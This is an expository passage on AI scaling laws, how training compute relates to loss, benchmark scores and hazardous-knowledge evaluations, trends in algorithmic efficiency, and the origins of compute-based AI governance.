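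Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their exponent was about 0.05, which gives a factor of 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, or an 11% reduction. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude. They also advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models, making the model 5.5 times larger but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens when compute increased tenfold. Developers largely followed this advice, training GPT-3 and several bigger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

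Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and came to another conclusion. They described the loss with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

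Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as compute grows, developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had earlier favored putting most of the added compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of its length, and most of their models were much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

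To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the corrected ones imply about 20. They are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the formula gives:

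| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A / N^α | B / D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| Small model, long training | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |

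Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. The percentage is small because most of the loss is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The part that training can remove falls by a third. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.035. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, about half the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, but its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher.

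The last row uses the parameter count and amount of training data of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its compute is about 20% higher than Chinchilla's, but its predicted loss is worse. This illustrates the formula and isn't an estimate of the real model's loss, because the row lies far outside the range of the original experiments and Meta used different data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models for longer than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Compute therefore predicts loss well only if developers divide it between parameters and data in a similar way.

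Fitting past runs is easier than predicting larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew.

A company that controls its own training methods can predict performance more accurately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It fitted L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and the prediction was very accurate when tested on internal code that was not in the training data. This is strong evidence that compute predicts loss within one company's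 training method, but outsiders comparing different companies' models cannot hold the method constant.

### From loss to benchmark scores

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The method only works for problems that every model can solve at least occasionally, so it cannot predict abilities that small models lack entirely. Those are the abilities that worry policymakers most.

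Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a model trained with just over some amount of compute might have a dangerous skill that smaller models showed no sign of.

In 2023, Schaeffer and others replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump on the test.

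Their argument explains only some of the jumps, since the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that others remain under smoother metrics. In some cases, otherwise identical models that start from different random weights split into those that learn the skill and those that do not. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options, as well as to the right one.

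In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved smoothly while another's did not. Lourie and colleagues reused existing experiments, and they acknowledge that better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

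Loss can still be a useful predictor. Models that reach the same loss tend to perform about equally well even if they differ in size, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that this holds across different network designs as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Regulators can rarely make that comparison because companies use different data and seldom publish their losses. In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still called reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

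### Compute and overall capability

Compute predicts average scores over many questions better than it predicts performance on single tasks. Owen (2024) found that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute increases, and that forecasting is especially hard before the curve turns steep. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise is about 17 points, but with much more scatter. Newer models also beat older ones trained with the same compute, and many of the best models are missing from the data because there are no compute estimates for them.

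In the largest recent analysis, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Like Ruan and others in 2024, they assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, with the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score / (1 − score)), rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their regression also included each model's developer and release period.

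A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores among all the models. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same score. Among larger models from the major developers, a tenfold increase raised the log-odds by only 0.47, less than half the effect among the smaller ones.

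Mertens and colleagues also say that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They got this figure by splitting the scores of the best early and late models into parts, so it doesn't measure how well compute ranks frontier models against each other. It also depends on the uncertain training compute of GPT-4.5, which they put at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^26. With their number, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's number and the same coefficient, it accounts for about three quarters. The main conclusion probably holds, because compute was still the largest factor when they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates for closed models.

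**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, so researchers need a way to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the results together puts every model on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes the capability values as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A five-point gain should mean the same anywhere on the scale. The fit uses neither compute nor release date, so any relation between compute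 and the ECI comes from the models' results.

Comparing models within one family best isolates the effect of compute, because the developer used much the same methods for all of them. In Epoch AI's current data, Llama 2 scores 98 points with 7 billion parameters and 114 with 70 billion, a gain of 15 points (before rounding) for ten times the compute. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 scores 115 and the largest 129, but the largest used about fifty times more compute, so the gain is roughly 8 points per tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues also found a lower slope for Llama 3.1 and could not explain it. One possible reason is that Meta used the largest version to improve the smaller ones in post-training, which would have raised their scores.

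Comparisons across developers are messier. The table lists well-known models in order of their estimated compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 114 | 106 to 118 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125 | 119 to 127 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | 125 to 131 |
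| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 138 | 135 to 139 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | 136 to 140 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 145 to 149 |

Over this 600-fold range, models trained with more compute always score higher. But DeepSeek-V2 scores 11 points higher than Llama 2 70B with only about 20% more compute, and it nearly matches GPT-4, which used about 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. Adding GPT-5 would break the pattern, because its score of 150 is higher than any in the table and it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

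The ECI of the best models without reasoning training has risen by 6 points a year, and that of the best reasoning models by 14. If ten times more compute adds 8 to 15 points, compute growth of 5x a year adds about 6 to 10. Compute growth could therefore account for all of the slower trend but only part of the faster one, although nobody has measured the gain from additional compute at the scale of today's largest runs. The rest of the faster trend presumably comes from better methods and from changes in post-training and inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Those three relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

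### Why a strong correlation can mislead

A correlation across models of all sizes reveals little about models of similar size. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds b points to a model's score, and everything else adds random variation with a standard deviation of e points. If s is the standard deviation of the models' compute, measured in orders of magnitude, the share of the variation in scores that compute explains is

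b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

If b = 10 and e = 5, compute explains 90% of the variation among models spread over many orders of magnitude (s = 1.5). It explains only 14% in a group with s = 0.2, where nearly all models are within a factor of 2.5 of the middle. A tenfold increase in compute has the same effect in both groups, but the differences in compute within the second group are small compared with the other sources of variation.

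Training compute is a very reliable way to tell a frontier model from one a thousand times smaller, but a poor way to rank two frontier models. A legal compute threshold therefore does well at excluding small models, but it treats two models on either side of the line differently even though the one below may well be more capable.

Compute and scores have also both risen steadily for years, so they would correlate strongly even if compute had no effect on scores. If each grew by a constant amount every year, their correlation would be perfect, and the calendar date would predict scores just as well as compute does. The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so benchmarks covering a long period tend to agree more than those that include only recent models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs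 of benchmarks but warns of this effect.

Researchers can separate the effect of compute from the passage of time by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, as Ho and colleagues did, or by controlling for release date. Mertens and colleagues divided their models into three release periods, none longer than a year, and found that compute still had a clear effect that release date did not explain. They got very similar results when they used single quarters.

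### From scores to dangerous abilities

Much less evidence links compute to the abilities that worry governments. Researchers can't safely test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so they often test related knowledge instead. The most common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that the questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse to answer them. The scores therefore reflect knowledge rather than willingness to help.

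Models with similar general capability scores can differ widely on questions about hazardous chemistry. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four models on the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. On the ECI, GPT-4o has 129 points, the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro range from 127 to 134, and o1 has 143. ECI scores would have predicted o1's strong result, but not GPT-4o's lead over two models with similar general scores. Four models and one subject are a small sample, but regulators have to make this kind of comparison when several models are close to a threshold.

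A general science score can also overstate dangerous knowledge. *FUSE* (2026) compared models' accuracy on a large set of chemistry and biology questions with their accuracy on 138 questions about knowledge that could enable harm. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 16.8 points lower on the narrower set. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 14.8 points lower, although it is about 40 points ahead of Claude 3 Haiku on the ECI.

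Extra training in a particular subject can change a model's abilities without adding much to its total compute. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make its freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible at biology. Researchers gave the model expert data and a web browser and applied more reinforcement learning. It then scored one point higher than OpenAI's stronger model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on the other biology tests. A developer could thus bring a weaker model close to a stronger one in a dangerous subject, though in this case the weaker model did not surpass the stronger one overall.

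Cybersecurity is easier to test directly, since researchers can give a model a vulnerable program and see whether it breaks in. The general ECI includes almost no such tests, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to build a separate index. Epoch AI's scaling makes this index rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so it can show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether cyber skills are growing faster or slower than other abilities.

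Epoch AI applied a version of this method to about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to carry out an attack. This is direct evidence of a dangerous skill, but the public figures for Mythos's training compute are guesses, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the advance came from a larger training run.

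## How the same capability comes to need less compute

Besides using larger training runs, researchers improve models by finding better network designs, training methods and data, so that each operation contributes more. To measure these efficiency gains, they fix a level of performance and track the least compute that any model needs to reach it. If the least compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in two years, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, or about 3.2x a year.

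### Estimates of the yearly gain

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to train an image recognition model to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7x a year (reported in Gundlach, Fogelson et al., *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so by 2019 about 10^16 was enough. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

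The compute needed for a given performance seems to have fallen faster for language models. In 2024, Anson Ho and others analysed hundreds of them and estimated that the compute needed had halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. They also estimated a total gain of 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, which works out to a slightly lower 2.5x a year. Epoch AI used a round 3x a year when it calculated how long a training run can usefully last.

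Other estimates are close to this. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and a study that got about 3x from the falling prices of openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This agreement is limited support for the estimate, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without training becoming more efficient.

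The newest estimate is higher. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that the training compute needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year, though they consider this broadly consistent with earlier work. Part of the difference is probably because the index scores finished models, so it includes gains from post-training, which estimates based on pretraining loss leave out.

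Comparing just two models can give almost any rate of efficiency improvement, because models from the same period differ so much in efficiency. DeepSeek-V2 nearly matched GPT-4 after 14 months with about a twentieth of the compute, which implies a rate of 14x a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A yearly average treats an improvement as a fixed multiplier, worth the same to a student with one chip as to a company with 100,000. To test this assumption, Gundlach and colleagues removed one innovation at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the transformer 7.9x as efficient as an older design. Because their benefits partly overlap, this is less than the 21.7x that multiplying the individual gains would have given, and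 both figures are far below 22,000x.

The researchers then compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at several scales. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. It needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This is what happens when two designs follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a × C^(−α) for the old design and b × C^(−β) for the new one, where C is compute. The new design matches the old one with C / f(C), where

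f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

Extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how large the total gain was at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
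| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7x |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

The second row is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice. This switch matters more as models grow. The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have brought an efficiency gain of only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in that time.

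The earlier averages therefore describe a developer that kept increasing its compute. One that trained models of the same size every year would have gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a related criticism by Whitfill, who argued in 2025 that the 22,000x estimate may be about ten times too high because larger models were also measured as more efficient.

The rate also depends on the baseline. If training compute for successive mixture-of-experts models grows at the trend rate for notable models, their advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

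The general finding seems more reliable than the exact figure of 3,360x. The results are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and the exact multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's fitted exponent. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. A factor of 6.5 between these results and the 22,000x estimate remains unexplained. Better training data and ways of splitting text into tokens could account for up to about 5x of that, but Gundlach and colleagues considered those figures too uncertain to include.

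Scale matters less for comparisons over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the gain is 3.3x. At the old scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5x. The bias from the change in scale is modest because compute has only tripled. Over a decade, compute grows by many orders of magnitude, so the bias can be very large.

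Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest estimates, about 1.6x a year with model size and the amount of data held fixed.

### How soon a tenth of the compute is enough

If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the time until a capability needs only a tenth as much compute is

years = ln 10 / ln a

At 3x a year, this is 2.303 / 1.099 ≈ 2.1 years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^25 in a little over two years. The other estimates give quite different answers:

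| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 4.9 |
| AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | 4.3 |
| Individual innovations at the scale of notable models | 2.1x | 3.1 |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI's round figure | 3x | 2.1 |
| Amodei's guess | 4x | 1.7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6x | 1.3 |

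The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. If a dollar buys 1.49x as much computing each year and efficiency gains cut the compute required by a factor of 3, the cost falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year and reaches a tenth of its original level in about 18 months.

In a 2023 paper, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that a developer with a given amount of compute can train a more capable model. Both happen at once, so the largest developers tend to reach a new capability first, and others follow as its cost falls.

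Suppose a leading developer uses 10^26 FLOP today and increases that amount 5x each year, while a smaller developer stays at 10^25. If both become 3x more efficient each year, the smaller developer can match today's leading model in 2.1 years. By then the leader uses 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, and its lead in compute has grown from 10x to 290x.

The example assumes that both developers learn of new methods at the same time and benefit equally. If gains are larger at larger scales, the leader benefits more and the smaller developer waits longer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this was the case over the past decade. Followers can still catch up quickly. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this case to show how much depends on algorithms.

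### Post-training, distillation and longer answers

Studies of language model efficiency mostly cover pre-training, but since late 2024 a large part of the models' improvement has come from training done after that stage. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how far the two can separate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. (This is Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer.) The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 gives the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch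 Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If ten times as much compute adds 8 to 15 points, as it did within Meta's Llama families, a 22-point gain would take roughly 30 to 560 times as much. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute rose at most about sixfold between the two models.

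Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can instead spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The reduction varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data.

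Some of this saving comes from shifting compute from training to inference. Reasoning models do better partly because they write out long intermediate steps, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^16 for one of 100,000. Even the longer answer uses less than a billionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run. But every answer requires more inference compute, and none of it counts toward the model's training compute.

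Distillation shifts compute from a small model's training run to a larger model's. When the small model learns from ordinary text, each example contains only the token that came next. The larger model can supply the probabilities of all the plausible next tokens, or complete worked solutions, so the small model learns more from each example and needs less compute to train.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but other things changed too, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much these models contributed.

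### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern. Instead, it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

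Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's first attempt at a GPT-5. The model came out in February 2025 to widespread disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Meanwhile, reasoning methods had made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and post-training still used so little compute that tripling it took very little extra.

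Epoch AI gives time as the main reason OpenAI did its expanded post-training on a smaller model. During reinforcement learning, the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Developers also need time to find out what works through experiments and to build a supply of good training problems. OpenAI couldn't easily wait, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

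OpenAI was also short of chips. One estimate is that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 200,000 H100s would need about 145 days. On the same estimate, the run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for experiments and customers.

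Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Other developers also kept their best models fairly small. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs kept growing about 5x a year, but the largest models were often not the best, and most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

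In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the pause would end and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. More post-training can improve a model with little extra compute only while post-training is a small part of the total. If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises the total by 2%. If the two are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total, and if post-training is ten times as large, the total becomes 2.8 times as large. With post-training growing perhaps tenfold every four months, Epoch AI thought it could not remain a small part of the total for much more than another year. It also said that training problems or a shortage of good data could hold compute back. Josh You didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

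OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not published its training compute, so the prediction can only be tested indirectly. The best evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

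GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has clearly returned to improving pre-training, as Epoch AI expected. But better data and methods also lower the loss, so the fall does not prove that GPT-6 took more compute. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says the sudden change could be a measurement artefact. Epoch AI's forecast may well be right, but it is unconfirmed.

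### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

Anthropic's loss also fell much faster in 2026. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take to train. He said that most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

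The largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026 if it had grown 5x a year from Grok 4. Many Claude models used less than a fiftieth of that amount, and some of them were still among the best available. The trend tracks the largest runs, not the most capable models, so the disclosure is consistent with it.

Outside estimates had been higher. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote one of the forum posts that put Anthropic's Mythos at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the models in the Opus 4 series. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov revised the assumptions to about half as many chips and 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Each change halves the total, so the revised estimate is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The original guess was off by a factor of four, well within the range expected of a speculative estimate when the developer has published almost nothing.

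Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. McCandlish's statement therefore neither supports nor contradicts the earlier guess for Mythos.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to revealing it, which makes it more credible. But the claim also makes Anthropic look more efficient than its rivals and supports its position on where legal thresholds should be. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to train any larger models that a Claude model learned from.

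机器之心 reports that Kaplan went further than McCandlish, saying algorithms have improved so fast that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if nothing limited the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore keep buying more chips every year while the training compute of its released models hardly grew.

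## From measured trends to the case for governing compute

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is slightly older than OpenAI's growth figures. In March 2018, two months before *AI and compute* came out, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) called hardware "one tangible point of control" for policymakers. Sastry and colleagues later named it as one of the first papers to make this point.

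Hwang's growth figure describes chips rather than training runs. The number of transistors per chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, a 62-fold increase, or a doubling every 18 months. Hwang uses this growth to explain why neural networks began to work so well, and complains that most writers on AI and society just treated computing power as the trigger for this progress, then moved on to what the technology could do.

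The case for governing compute rests on how companies make and use chips. Hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor, and harder to move out of a regulator's reach. Hwang noted that techniques such as self-play let developers substitute computing power for data, which favours companies that already own a lot of it. But Hwang warned that hardware might not remain a point of control, because new methods might need less compute, and dependence on scarce hardware would give researchers a reason to look for them.

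### How the growth figures entered the argument

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, cite OpenAI's 2018 study without giving the growth rate it reported. Clark had by then left OpenAI for Anthropic. They wanted governments to track many things, including bias in facial recognition, benchmark results and the cost of research. They treat compute mainly as an early warning. They write that for language models there is "a direct relationship" between the compute used in development and the potential for benefit and harm, so governments should watch where developers use large amounts of it.

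The source cited for this claim is the 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues, which measured loss, not benefit or harm. The claim therefore skips the two weakest steps in the argument, from loss to abilities and from abilities to consequences. The proposal was modest. Governments would read papers and test commercially available systems, with no privileged access to company information. That approach could work for measuring compute only while developers published enough to estimate it.

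A month later, Lennart Heim began publishing *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts written during a summer fellowship. Using 45 systems released between 2012 and mid-2021, Heim found that training compute doubled every 6.2 months, compared with every 3.4 months in OpenAI's estimate. This means compute grew 3.8x a year rather than 11.5x. The series uses the trend mostly to forecast when developers might have enough compute to train AI that transforms society as much as the industrial revolution did, given an estimate of how much compute that would take.

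The part on governance is short and relies on facts other than the measured growth trends. Large-scale computing needs buildings the size of football fields, a great deal of energy and cooling water, and chips from a concentrated supply chain, whether the doubling time is three months or ten. Heim also had the impression, from talking to people in the field, that they largely agreed on the goal of restricting less cautious developers' access to compute.

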